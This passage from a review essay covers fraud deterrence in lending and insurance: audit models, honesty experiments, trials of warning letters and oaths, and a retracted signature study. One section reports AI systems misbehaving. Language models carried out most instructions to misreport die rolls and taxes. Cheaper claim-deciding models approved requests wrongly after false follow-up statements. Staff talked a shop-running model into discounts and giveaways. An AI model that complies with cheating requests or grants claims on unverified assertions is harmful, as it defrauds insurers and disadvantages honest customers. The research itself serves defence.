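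If applicants do switch, planning the checks becomes much harder. Checking assets does not deter someone who can inflate her income just as well, so the lender has to choose which combination of features to check. With many features and a fixed cap on the number of checks, no known method finds the best combination quickly in every case. If the lender can instead buy as many checks as it likes at a constant price, finding the plan that deters the most people becomes manageable again.

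The best plan usually leaves some applicants faking, because applicants differ in how much they lose when caught. Someone who stands to lose 2 stops faking her assets at a 20% detection rate. Someone with no reputation to protect and no money for a fine loses only the loan, worth 1, and stops at 40%. If there are few such applicants, doubling the checks on everyone to deter them costs more than their fakes do.

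If faking is worth stopping, the best level of checking is the lowest that stops it, because checks sometimes accuse honest people. In one of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's simulations, the cheapest fake costs 0.05, a caught applicant loses 6, and a check accuses honest people 22% as often as it catches fakers. Nobody fakes once the detection rate passes about 16%, and at that rate the lender wrongly accuses about 3.5% of honest applicants. Doubling the detection rate raises that share to about 7% without deterring anyone else. At a detection rate of about 76%, an honest applicant expects to lose as much from a false accusation as the loan is worth to her, and she stops applying. Honest applicants with other offers stop at much lower rates.

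### Frequent checks or harsh penalties

A 20% chance of losing 2 deters the same people as a 5% chance of losing 8. If checks accuse honest people a tenth as often as they catch fakers, the first penalty leads to false accusations against 2% of honest applicants and the second against only 0.5%. A firm prefers the rarer, harsher penalty because it then pays for fewer checks and loses fewer good customers.

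A planner who counts the harm to the people accused may prefer the mild scheme, because Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that this harm grows faster than the penalty. If it grows with the square of the penalty, a penalty four times as heavy does sixteen times the harm to each of a quarter as many people, or four times the harm overall. In that version of the model, the best penalty doesn't depend on how tempting the fake is, so when temptation rises, the planner checks more often and keeps the penalty the same.

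If harm grew only in proportion to the penalty, the two schemes would do equal harm in total, and the planner would also want rare checks because they are cheaper. Harm plausibly grows faster than that, since a fine that empties someone's bank account can also leave her unable to pay the rent. But nobody has measured the harm in a form that could go into the formula, so we can't yet use the theory to work out how mild the planner's penalty should be.

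The conclusion also changes if the law fixes the penalty, as it partly does for insurers. In another simulation, with 12,000 applicants and a fixed penalty, the best detection rate was about 80% for the firm and about 75% for welfare. So a firm tends to check too little when it can choose its penalties, but may check slightly too much when it can't. In both cases the firm ignores the harm to the people it wrongly accuses.

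### Choosing whom to check

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti choose which features to check, while Estornell and colleagues choose which people to check and find that the best choice depends on whether places are limited.

If a lender sets a fixed bar, everyone who scores above it gets the loan. Some of these applicants clear it on facts the lender already holds, so they could not have gained by lying and checking them is a waste. Everyone else who clears the bar should face the same chance of a check. Any lie that clears the bar gets the same loan, so if the lender checked claims of £30,000 in assets more often than claims of £20,000, liars would claim £20,000. The chance of a check is then the number of checks divided by the number of successful applicants who could have gained by lying. With 100 checks, it is 25% if there are 400 such applicants and 12.5% if there are 800.

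This seems to contradict the red-flag ranking of Dionne and colleagues, but that ranking relies on flags that a fraudster can't fully control. In the model by Estornell and colleagues, a fraudster knows the rule and can report anything, so she picks whichever report is checked least often. Real claims are probably a mixture, because a claimant chooses the amount but has less control over whether a witness contradicts her.

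When places are scarce, as with housing for homeless people, only the highest scorers get one, so the value of a lie depends on what everyone else reports. When the agency catches a liar, her place goes to the next person in line. Finding the best plan for choosing whom to check is intractable in general, even with four applicants, but checking all the winners at the same rate comes close. With 100 places and a fine worth twice a place, 34 checks are enough to make lying unprofitable for everyone. With 20 checks, the most anyone can gain by lying is at most 0.4 of a place higher than under the best possible plan. Estornell and colleagues also show that working out how much incentive to lie remains is harder than choosing whom to check, though simulation gives good estimates under a fixed bar.

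Equal checking rates suit yes-or-no decisions. Where the payment rises with the claim, bigger lies earn more and need more checks. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, study a home exam in which students report their own marks. The best plan that never gives an honest student less than her true mark has a cutoff, say 50 out of 100. Anyone who reports 50 or less gets 50 without a check. If the worst penalty is a mark of zero, the teacher checks 37.5% of those who report 80 and 50% of those who report 100. A liar then gets 50 on average whatever she reports, so she gains nothing. An insurer couldn't copy this plan directly, because the plan would pay the cutoff amount to people who had lost nothing. The guarantee to honest students also assumes that a second exam reveals the true mark. If that exam gives only a noisy reading, the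 problem becomes much harder, and the paper's methods are good but not necessarily optimal.

Checks can also push people towards real improvement. Estornell, Chen and colleagues, in *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* (2023), study a bank that rejects credit card applicants and tells them what would get them approved, such as paying off a debt. Some pay it off and others just say they have. The best plan is again to check all approved applicants at the same rate, whether the bank wants profit or wants as many people as possible to improve. A bank interested only in profit would also be willing to spend a considerable part of its audit budget helping people to improve. Unlike the subsidy in Hu and colleagues' paradox, this one pays for changes that make people better borrowers.

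Chen, Estornell and colleagues point out in *To Give or Not to Give?* that telling rejected applicants how to qualify also shows other people what to fake, especially when applicants share the advice. A lender that doesn't check what applicants tell it therefore has a reason to explain less to the people it turns down.

### What the models assume

Most of these results assume that applicants know the rule and how often the lender checks. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that hiding the audit rate usually gains nothing, but they assume that people who don't know the rate guess too low. If people guess too high, hidden audits deter more than published ones, and Lang and Wambach's work on uncertainty suggests another reason for secrecy. Hiding the scoring rule is riskier. Hardt and colleagues note that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from decisions. *Strategic Classification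 in the Dark* (2021) concerns a lender that hides its rule and so no longer knows what applicants believe about it. If the lender designs its score as though applicants knew the real rule, the score can perform badly.

The models also assume that applicants respond optimally, which Milli and colleagues themselves think is unlikely in practice. People learn a system gradually and from each other, as when romance novelists used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's recommendations. A lender that raises its bar to stop perfect gamers when most applicants aren't yet gaming makes it harder for honest people to get loans, so Milli and colleagues suggest raising it in steps.

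Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik assume that only the risk of a check deters lying. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) describes an alternative by Kartik (2009), in which people are also reluctant to lie, and more so the further the lie is from the truth. They would then have little reluctance to exaggerate slightly, which fits claim padding fairly well. The size of a lie may also affect the chance of detection, which Ebrahimi and Franceschetti leave out of their main model. If a lender catches 40% of full-size fakes and the chance of detection grows with the square of the size, it catches 10% of half-size fakes. An applicant who spreads the lie over two answers then faces a 19% risk overall, so exaggerating a little on each answer is safer than inventing one large item.

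Finally, the lender has to know what faking costs applicants. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam in a Brazilian social network with deliberately inaccurate costs, and it still beat a standard classifier when there was only a small amount of gaming. That is encouraging, but the result may not carry over to loan applicants. A lender can try to estimate the cost from its own checks, but it never sees what the people it deterred would otherwise have done. The cost can also fall. If image software cut the cost of a fake payslip in the lender example from 0.3 to 0.1, the detection rate needed to protect the income question would rise from 15% to 25%, and a lender still using the old figure would face more faking without having changed anything.

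## Experiments on lying to AI systems, and on how easily they are persuaded

Audit theory assumes that each person has some moral reluctance to lie, and an insurer needs a rough idea of how strong it is to work out how many audits are enough. That reluctance may be weaker when the applicant types into a form or talks to a chatbot and no person hears the lie. Researchers have tested this with games in which people can lie for money. They have also tested whether AI systems that decide claims accept false statements from the people they serve.

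### Coin tosses reported to people and to machines

For *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2018), Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche asked students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results. A table showed whether heads or tails paid 2 Swiss francs on each toss, so a student could earn up to 20 francs. Nobody watched, so the researchers could not tell whether a particular student had lied, but they could estimate how much a group had lied because honest students win about half their tosses.

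Suppose a group reports winning 60 of every 100 tosses. About 50 of those wins were real, so the group reported 10 of its 50 losses as wins, a cheating rate of 20%. In general, the cheating rate is twice the reported share of wins, minus one. This assumes that nobody reports a win as a loss.

In the first experiment, 468 students each reported in one of four ways. They called the experimenter on Skype without video, typed to the experimenter in a chat, filled in an online form, or called an automated line that played recordings of the experimenters' voices. They all knew that nobody would ask follow-up questions. Students cheated less when a person received the report. The cheating rate was 7.6% for calls and 11.8% for chat, compared with 20.2% for the recorded voice and 23.4% for the form. The differences between call and chat, and between recorded voice and form, were small enough to be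 due to chance. The researchers ran the call and form groups twice, a year apart, and got almost the same results.

Students who reported to a machine cheated three times as often as those who reported to a person, but this cost the researchers only about 1.60 francs more per student. An honest student earns 10 francs on average. Most of the difference came from big lies. About 21% of students who reported to a machine claimed eight or more wins, compared with 8% of those who reported to a person and 5.5% expected by chance. Reports of six or seven wins were about equally common in both groups. Maréchal and colleagues think people want the listener to consider them honest, and that six wins out of ten arouses no suspicion. If the same holds for insurance, a human claims handler would discourage invented losses more than small exaggerations.

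In a second experiment, 380 new students first did the coin task under the same conditions, then chose between the form and a call for another round. About half chose each. Students were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win they had reported in the first round. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that firms could offer customers a choice of channel and audit more of those who avoid speaking to a person.

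Choosing the form would be a weak red flag. As a rough illustration, suppose 66% of dishonest claimants choose it, compared with 50% of honest ones. With the 8% fraud rate that Dionne and colleagues used for their European insurer, choosing the form would raise the chance of fraud only to about 10%, well below the 22% at which an audit paid for itself. The insurer would also be auditing many people who prefer forms because they are deaf, work nights or speak the language badly. But a cheat who avoids this flag has to talk to a person, and cheats seem to lie less when they do, which is an advantage most other flags lack.

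### Chatbots, forms and guilt

The machines in Zurich were a web form and a recorded voice from 2013 and 2014, so they provide little evidence about modern chatbots. In a newer experiment by Biener and Waeber (2024), cited in Protte and Djawadi's *Human vs. algorithmic auditors* (2025), people reported a private random draw to a human or a chatbot and were more honest with the human. Cues that the other party could act on its own account made people more honest with humans but not with chatbots. However, people were as honest on plain online forms as in chat with a human.

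The two experiments gave different results on how honestly people fill in forms, which matters because many insurers already use them. If forms encourage lying as much as the Zurich results suggest, an insurer that has moved from phone calls to forms is already getting less honest answers, and adding a chatbot changes little. If people are as honest on forms as in chats with a human, replacing forms with a chatbot could make answers less honest. Neither result gives an insurer a reason to expect applicants to be more honest with a chatbot than on a form.

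Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, conclude that people are more willing to cheat an AI system than a person because they expect to feel less guilty about it. *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters* reports one field study and four experiments with imagined scenarios, and finds more unethical behaviour when the AI agent acts as a servant than when it acts as a partner. An insurer could, at almost no cost, change how its chatbot introduces itself. But people may act differently with their own claims than they say they would in an imagined scenario.

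### When a person or a program may check

Participants in the experiments described so far could lie without being caught. Protte and Djawadi added checks and penalties and varied who carried them out. Each of the 170 students in their Paderborn experiment drew a numbered card in private and typed in the number. One student per session won €15 times the number they had reported. Without telling the students, the researchers had put a 2 on 95 of the 100 cards, so they could identify nearly every lie.

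One lottery then decided whether someone would look at the winner's card, with a chance of 10% for each point reported, so 60% for a 6. If the card didn't match the report, a second lottery decided whether there was a penalty, with a chance that depended on how far the report was from the truth. A student who drew a 2 and reported a 6 had a 40% chance of a penalty overall. Telling the truth would have paid this student €30, a successful lie €90 and a failed lie €15, so the lie was worth €60 on average. By the audit formula, t/(t + B), making this lie unprofitable would have taken an 80% chance of a penalty. About half of the students told the truth anyway, which fits the idea that many people have scruples, though some may have disliked the risk.

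An experimenter ran the lotteries with numbered balls for some students, and a computer program ran them with the same odds for others. Half of the groups knew the rules, while the rest knew only that a person or machine would decide whether to check and whether to reduce the prize.

| Who checked | Rules | Students | Lied | Lied as much as possible | Average size of a lie, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
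| Person | Known | 48 | 48% | 13% | 2.3 |
| Machine | Known | 41 | 49% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Person | Hidden | 43 | 40% | 21% | 3.1 |
| Machine | Hidden | 38 | 58% | 47% | 3.7 |

The students who didn't know the rules told bigger lies when a machine checked than when a person did, but for those who knew the rules, it made no difference who checked. The share of students who lied also varied, but the differences could be due to chance.

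Protte and Djawadi expected that hidden rules might push people to an all-or-nothing choice. Under the known rules, a small lie was safer than a big one, but someone who can't see the rules has no reason to think so and may as well report a 6. This is evidence against Lang and Wambach's idea that an insurer can deter fraud by keeping its audit policy vague, at least when software does the auditing. It also suggests a use for published rules, since claimants who cheat may cheat by less if they know that larger claims get more checks. Müller and colleagues warned that customers could learn an exact cutoff and stay under it, but this danger is smaller when the chance of a check rises gradually with the amount.

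This is one small experiment, though. The comparison between a hidden human and a hidden machine rests on 39 liars, and its p-value of 0.044 is only just statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers did not register their hypotheses in advance, and they ran only two or three sessions for each combination of auditor and rules. The increase in the size of lies when the machine's rules were hidden is much larger relative to the noise, so I expect that finding to hold up best if someone repeats the experiment.

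### Deductibles and the next premium

An insurance contract can change how much people want to lie. Larger deductibles may have led to more misreporting in Fiederling and von Bieberstein's experiment because inflating a claim then feels like getting one's own money back. A driver with a £1,900 repair and a £250 deductible receives £1,650, but if she claims £2,150, she receives the full cost of the repair.

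Tying the premium to past claims, the remedy in that experiment, should in theory deter invented losses better than padded ones. If any claim adds £80 to each of the next three premiums, inventing a loss gains a driver £240 less. A driver who claims for a real £1,900 loss pays the £240 whether or not she pads the claim, so if she cares only about money, the increase gives her no reason not to pad it. To discourage padding, the increase would have to grow with the amount claimed, and then honest people with large losses would pay the most.

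### Asking software to lie

Applicants can also have an AI assistant fill in the form for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes lying easier. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, up to 60 cents. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest.

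Other participants had a program report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. When they wrote out which number to report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from, about half did. When they set a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", about 15% did. The results were nearly the same in a second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without spelling it out.

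The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so about 14% of people choosing at random would have counted as honest. Some people who picked a middle setting may have meant it as a compromise or not thought of it as cheating. Still, the gap between writing rules and choosing examples suggests that a customer who would never type a false mileage might tell an assistant to "get me the cheapest quote".

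Cheating through an assistant also requires the assistant to carry out the instructions. In a further study, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or a language model, and asked for about as much cheating from either. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. The models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll game, and about 60% in a second game in which people declared earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross.

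Warnings to the models reduced this. A specific ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's own instructions, worked best, while general reminders about honesty were less effective. An insurer doesn't control its customers' assistants, but it could put such a ban next to the question on its form, where an assistant would read it. Köbis and colleagues did not test that. The models they used, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old, so compliance rates may be quite different today.

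### Language models that take the customer's word

A language model that decides claims has to distinguish the insurer's records from what the customer says. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Follow-Up Effect* with 130 invented refund, insurance, university and bank requests. The model received the written rules, a fact sheet marked as verified and a customer note marked as unverified. In each case, the rules clearly required a refusal because one item, such as a receipt, was missing from the records, so any approval based on the note was a mistake.

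Arguments, emotional appeals and insults raised wrong approvals by at most 3.1 percentage points. False statements that supplied the missing fact raised them by 6 to 22 points in four model families below the frontier, when the models answered without reasoning first. One of them, Seed-2.0-Mini, did worse in some ways with reasoning, approving 42% of requests with a forged supervisor's approval, compared with under 4% without reasoning.

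The same false statement worked much better as a reply to a refusal than as part of the original request. The table shows the share of initially refused requests that each model then wrongly approved. The last column shows the results when the researchers instructed the model to treat everything the customer writes as unverified.

| Model | Reasoning | False statement in the request | Same statement after a refusal | After a refusal, with the instruction |
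|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Off | 39% | 85% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | On | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Off | 20% | 37% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Off | 9% | 44% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | On | 3% | 22% | 1% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | Off | 36% | 80% | 59% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | On | 47% | 95% | 41% |

The refusal itself doesn't seem to be the cause. A separate message sent after a neutral acknowledgement still got more approvals than the same words inside the request in six of the seven settings, and a second run confirmed this in four. This may be because the models treat a later message as more up to date than the records. When Yao and colleagues added a line saying that the records had been rechecked and had not changed, only Seed with reasoning still showed a significant gap.

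Honest claimants often send a missing receipt later, so an insurer can't ignore follow-up messages. Yao and colleagues recommend checking new evidence separately and counting it only once it is on the verified fact sheet. The insurer then relies on the document check to tell whether the receipt is genuine.

The instruction to distrust customers can also hurt honest people. When the fact sheet itself confirmed the missing item, Claude Haiku 5.5 without reasoning approved 77% of requests when given the instruction and 86% without it. The instruction made no difference to 15 requests that the rules clearly allowed. The instruction also worked poorly after a message promising to consider further information, which a claims system would naturally send. Even with the instruction, DeepSeek without reasoning then approved 45% of the false follow-ups.

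The strongest model in the test, GPT-6.1-Sol, approved none of the requests it should have refused. This slightly overstates its accuracy, because the researchers used the same model to help select the cases and kept only those it had labelled correctly. I would still read the result as a sign that better models largely avoid this error. But the cheaper models did make errors, and insurers with many small claims have a reason to use them. The models also had to approve or refuse at once, while a real claims system could ask for the receipt.

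Repeating a false statement seems to be less effective than supplying a new one. When requests were still being refused in three of the settings, Yao and colleagues sent third and fourth messages and got one approval in 782 attempts. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which seven models affirmed a repeated falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. Those falsehoods included a square with five sides, which a model can reject based on its training, but its training doesn't cover whether a particular customer owns a stand mixer.

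### Past decisions, friendly agents and bad grammar

Some approval systems look up similar past cases before they decide. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) changed only the recorded outcomes of three past cases from refusal to approval, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate for new requests rose by 39 percentage points. Four of the seven models tested leaned towards the recorded outcomes. A warning that past decisions might be wrong cut the effect on DeepSeek to 22 points. In a system like this, a lie that succeeds once could make later lies more likely to succeed, because the approval becomes a past case that the system can look up.

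The company's own instructions also matter. *DRIP-R* (2026), which tests AI agents on ambiguous shop refund policies, found that every model refused requests less often when told to be very helpful than when told to be direct. A company that makes its claims agent friendlier may therefore also make it more generous to both honest and dishonest customers.

Models can also respond to features of a message that are unrelated to its truth. In an example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model approved a $3,064 loan for an applicant with a credit score of 584. It rejected an application with the same finances but frequent grammatical errors, and gave the credit score as the reason. One example can't show how common this is. If it is common, honest applicants who write badly would be at an unfair disadvantage, which a fraudster could avoid by having an AI assistant write the application.

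### A shopkeeper that gave discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small real-world test of AI pricing, in which a modified version of the company's Claude model ran a shop in its San Francisco office lunchroom. The shop lost money in the first phase. Anthropic reported that staff persuaded the model to hand out numerous discount codes and to lower prices it had already quoted. The model also gave away some items, including a tungsten cube, and didn't reliably learn from these mistakes when staff pointed them out.

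In the second phase, Anthropic added another AI agent as the shopkeeper's boss, to set goals and approve its plans. The technology news site The Decoder reported that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and called the results mixed. The customers were mostly employees who enjoyed testing the system, so the losses are not evidence of how ordinary shoppers would behave.

An insurer can avoid much of this problem by using a fixed formula to calculate the premium from recorded answers. A customer can still lie about her mileage, but she can't haggle as she could with a chatbot allowed to grant discounts at its discretion.

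### What small stakes leave out

The sums in these experiments were tiny compared with insurance claims. A lie earned a few cents in the die-roll game, a few francs in Zurich and at most €60 extra for a single winner in Paderborn, while padding a repair bill can bring in hundreds of pounds. A larger sum is more tempting, but taking it may also feel worse, so we can't tell from these games whether more or fewer people would lie for larger sums. Maréchal and colleagues cite studies in which the coin task predicted real misconduct, such as travelling without a ticket and adulterating milk. That is a reason to trust the game for ranking groups by honesty, but we can't infer the share of padded claims from a 23% cheating rate.

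Experiments in which nobody can detect a lie isolate one motive, the wish to be honest or to look honest. Insurance customers also worry about losing the whole claim or ending up on a fraud register. If that fear already stops most of the people whom a human listener would stop, replacing claims staff with software would change little. The switch would matter more for padded claims, where the customer may know that no engineer could prove a dent was old. The Zurich students also knew that nobody would question them, whereas a claims handler or a chatbot can ask when the dent appeared.

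An insurer could apply the method of the coin-toss experiments to real claims without identifying individual liars. If it randomly assigned drivers to report by phone, form or chatbot, their real losses would be about the same on average in each group, so a difference in the average amount claimed would come from the channel. The insurer would have to count the people who gave up partway, because a long phone queue could also reduce the amounts claimed by driving away honest customers.

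## Randomized trials of warnings and honesty statements

Insurers and public agencies have run randomized trials with real customers to test the wording of letters, forms and recorded messages. Some messages warned of checks and penalties, while others appealed to people's honesty or asked them for a promise. The researchers compared the reports of people who received a message with those of people who did not. In most of the trials, the researchers did not know which reports were true.

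### Four trials with insurance customers

The most encouraging result comes from theft claims in Quebec, where Blais and Bacher (2007, *Situational Deterrence and Claim Padding*) ran a four-insurer test of a letter about the penalties for padding. They had earlier tried a similar letter at one insurer (Bacher and Blais 2005, *L'introduction d'un stimulus dissuasif pour contrer la majoration excessive des réclamations*). Martuza, Skard and colleagues (2022, *Do honesty-nudges really work?*) added prompts to a large Nordic insurer's online claim form. Christodoulou, Samuell and colleagues (2022, *Counteracting dishonesty strategies*) played recorded messages to people applying for life insurance in Oceania.

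| Trial | Customers | Message | What the researchers measured | Without message | With message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacher and Blais | 80 theft claims | Letter on penalties | Average amount claimed | $4,229 | $3,443 |
| Blais and Bacher | 765 theft claims | Letter on penalties | Claim as a share of the value of the insurable goods | 5.81% | 5.16% |
| Martuza and colleagues | 5,704 online claims | Three honesty prompts | Five indicators of fraud | No significant difference | No significant difference |
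| Christodoulou and colleagues | 2,744 applicants | Lying harms other customers | Changed answer to "smoker" | 2.97% | 3.70% |
| Christodoulou and colleagues | 2,668 applicants | The insurer does good works | Changed answer to "smoker" | 2.97% | 4.35% |

The insurer's letter in the Quebec trial warned that it would prosecute anyone who exaggerated a claim, listed the penalties and added that society considers padding a claim dishonest. Claimants received it when they were about to list what the thieves had taken. They also had to sign a claim form with a short version of the warning. According to CrimeSolutions' *Deterrent-Letter Project*, a US Justice Department summary of the trial, the average claim was $2,470 with the letter and $2,781 without it, a difference of about 11%. The letter worked whether an adjuster handed it over or mailed it.

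The averages need some caution because the same summary gives an average of $3,106 for all 765 claims, more than the average in either group. That can't happen if all three figures cover the same claims, so the researchers probably trimmed or adjusted the largest claims, which ran up to $82,314. The statistically significant result is for the ratio of claim to value.

Nobody knew what the thieves had taken, so the smaller claims were not necessarily more honest. Because the letter was assigned at random, it probably caused the fall in claim size, but it may have done so partly by frightening honest people into leaving out things they had no receipt for.

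The 2005 trial found a larger difference, about 19%, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). That doesn't contradict the later result, because claims varied so much that a trial with about 40 people in each group could reliably have detected only a fall of about $2,100 (half the average claim) or more.

The smaller trial is more useful for what it suggests about adjusters, who knew which claimants had received the letter. Both groups were paid about 80% of what they asked for. But when an adjuster had doubts about a claim, the payout tended to fall only if the claimant had not received the letter. Bacher and Blais suggest that adjusters trusted people more once they had warned them. With 80 claims this is little more than a guess, but it matters for interpreting an earlier Quebec trial by Tremblay and colleagues (2000), who found that a letter reduced the amounts insurers paid.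 They did not analyse the amounts people claimed, so some of the reduction may have come from the adjusters.

A letter to the claimant also does not reach other people who influence the amount claimed. Bacher and Blais describe an experiment by Tracy and Fox (1989), who took similar damaged cars to many garages. The garages gave significantly higher estimates when they believed an insurer would pay.

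The much larger Nordic trial tested a declaration signed at the start of the form, a statement of what most other customers do, an appeal to solidarity, and combinations of these. None significantly reduced any of the five indicators. Customers who saw a prompt wrote longer descriptions of their losses, perhaps because they took more care, or because some worked harder on a false story. The effects also seemed to go in different directions depending on customers' age and loyalty, but Martuza and colleagues looked for this only afterwards, and patterns found that way are often due to chance.

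Unlike the Quebec letter, the three Nordic prompts did not threaten a check or a penalty. That could explain the different results, but the trials also differed in country, decade, type of loss and outcome measured.

Lying about smoking on a life insurance application is worth much more money than padding a small claim, because admitting to smoking can double the premium. The insurer in Christodoulou's trial did not use medical tests to check. Before the trial, only 4.5% of applicants told their financial adviser that they had smoked in the past year, compared with the 15% to 16% expected from national figures. An employee of the insurer then phoned each applicant and asked again. Before the question, every applicant heard a recording about the duty to answer accurately and the insurer's right to verify answers when it receives a claim. On two days out of every three, the recording began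 with one of the extra messages.

Without an extra message, 2.97% of applicants (39 people) changed their answer to "smoker". The message about the insurer's charitable work raised this to 4.35%, or roughly 19 more admissions among 1,357 people. The researchers call the increase significant, but their main test treats the 2.97% rate as exact, although it is based on so few people. A two-sided test comparing the groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.06. The message about harm to other customers had a smaller effect that was not significant. (The paper's text gives 3.77% for this group, but its detailed figures add up to 3.70%.) The researchers warn that they would have needed about 5,800 applications to detect the larger effect reliably and about 16,000 for the smaller one.

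Even in the group with the best result, fewer than 10% of applicants ended up as declared smokers. Part of the remaining gap may be real, since people who buy life insurance may smoke less than average.

Two weaker sources report different results. Mitchell and Cheung (2021), in *Opportunistic Insurance Fraud*, report that most of the messages they tested on application and claim forms worked better than no message, but a consultancy published the work, which presents the results as a way for insurers to increase revenue. *Nudging Towards Honesty*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, tested prompts on disability insurance clients of the Dutch insurer Achmea. The prompts increased replies but did not change the degree of incapacity that people reported.

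### The signature at the top of the form

For almost a decade, the best-known evidence on honesty statements concerned where people sign them. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) argued that a signature at the end of a form comes too late, because by then anyone who lied has already found an excuse, and that people who sign first have honesty in mind as they fill in the answers.

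The paper reported two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field trial with a car insurer. In the first experiment, 37% of those who signed at the top of a mock tax form overstated their earnings, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. In the field trial, 13,488 policyholders supposedly reported the odometer readings of 20,741 cars. Customers who signed at the top appeared to have driven 26,098 miles per car since their last report, compared with 23,671 for those who signed at the bottom. The researchers estimated that this difference of about 10% was worth at least $48 a year in premium per car. Because moving a signature box costs almost nothing, governments tried to apply the idea.

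The same five researchers then helped to overturn that finding. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies with 5,794 participants, none of which found that signing first reduced cheating. The last study repeated the original paper's first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people, enough to detect an effect one-seventh as large. The paper also mentions an unsuccessful test of the same change on tax forms at a British local authority.

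Kristal and colleagues also noticed a problem in the field data. Before the trial began, customers who signed at the top had about 15,000 fewer miles on their cars than the others. Random assignment of so many customers should have made the starting mileages nearly equal, and this gap was six times the size of the reported effect. They suggested that the randomization had failed, and posted the data.

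Anonymous researchers found worse problems in the file and published their evidence with Data Colada, a blog whose writers check published research, in August 2021. Most people should drive a middling distance, and a few should drive a great deal. In this file, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and nobody had driven further than that. People who write down an odometer reading often round it to a number such as 17,500. The older readings in the file included many round numbers, but the newer ones had no more than chance would produce. Half of the older readings for customers' first cars were in a different font from the rest. The customers in one font had near-twins in the other, whose cars had all driven further by less than 1,000 miles.

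Data Colada concluded that someone had copied half of the customers, added small random numbers to disguise the copies and made up all the new readings with a random number generator. The data could not show who did it. The journal retracted the paper in 2021. Two years later the insurer, The Hartford, said it had supplied data on only about 3,700 policies and that someone had manipulated the data, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2023). Dan Ariely, the researcher who obtained the file, said his only involvement with the data was getting it from the company. Even the half of the file that Data Colada took to be the original has 6,744 customers, about 3,000 more than The Hartford says it sent.

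In 2023, Data Colada also questioned the data from the first laboratory experiment. Behavioral Scientist's *Harvard Professor Under Scrutiny for Alleged Data Fraud* describes this as an allegation against another of the five researchers, Francesca Gino. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) reports that a different journal retracted a 2002 paper by Ariely on deadlines in September 2026, after Data Colada found signs of tampering in its data as well. Ariely said that the data could not be trusted and that he was not sure how this had happened.

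An insurer therefore has no reason to expect any effect from moving the signature box to the top of the form. The Nordic trial, in which real claimants signed first, supports this. Kristal and colleagues stress that they compared signing at the top with signing at the bottom, and did not test signing against not signing. *Collective Honesty?* reports a small laboratory test that did. In it, 2 of 20 people who signed at the top over-reported their results, compared with 9 of 23 who signed nothing. With so few participants, this result is a reason to test honesty statements in larger trials, but it is weak evidence that they work.

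### Promises to be honest

Larger tests of honesty statements exist, though not with insurance customers. Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) gave 21,506 people in the UK and the US an online task in which they could gain by evading a tax. Each person saw one of 21 honesty oaths or none. About half of the oaths reliably increased the share of tax paid, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, according to the Prague University of Economics and Business' *Management summary Research Study "Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths"*. The best oath cut evasion nearly in half. Experts were somewhat better than members of the public at predicting which oaths would work, but neither group was reliable, so an insurer can't just pick the wording that sounds most convincing.

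Other researchers have found smaller effects. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a series of studies in which an oath lowered the odds of cheating by about a fifth, enough to reduce the number of cheaters in a group of 100 from 30 to about 25. In one of the studies, the oath made people less honest, perhaps because they resented having to swear it. NHH's *Imagine you could lie for $100* describes three experiments with more than 7,000 people in Norway and the US, in which a non-binding promise reduced dishonesty by 25%. Only the participants knew what number they had thought of before rolling a die, so fear of being caught can't explain the result.

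These experiments show that a promise can have some effect on strangers in a short online task. Claimants, however, have usually signed many such declarations before and may feel that the insurer owes them something. The paper on commitment itself notes that earlier studies, especially those in real settings, found no evidence that oaths work.

### Unemployment claimants and a risk score

A message can only change the answers of people who have something to hide. In *Catch me if you can*, Hauser, Greene and DeCelles (2025) tested this idea with 9,833 people claiming unemployment benefit online in one US state over three weeks in 2016.

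Claimants had to report on the website every week whether they had worked in the previous week, and the state deducted any earnings from their payment. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see either no message or one of several messages every week. The message appeared in a pop-up window after claimants reported no earnings and pressed the submit button, and they could still go back and change their answer. A machine learning model also scored each claim from 1 to 100 for fraud risk, based on the claimant's history and behaviour on the site. The agency kept the details of the model secret so that people couldn't game it.

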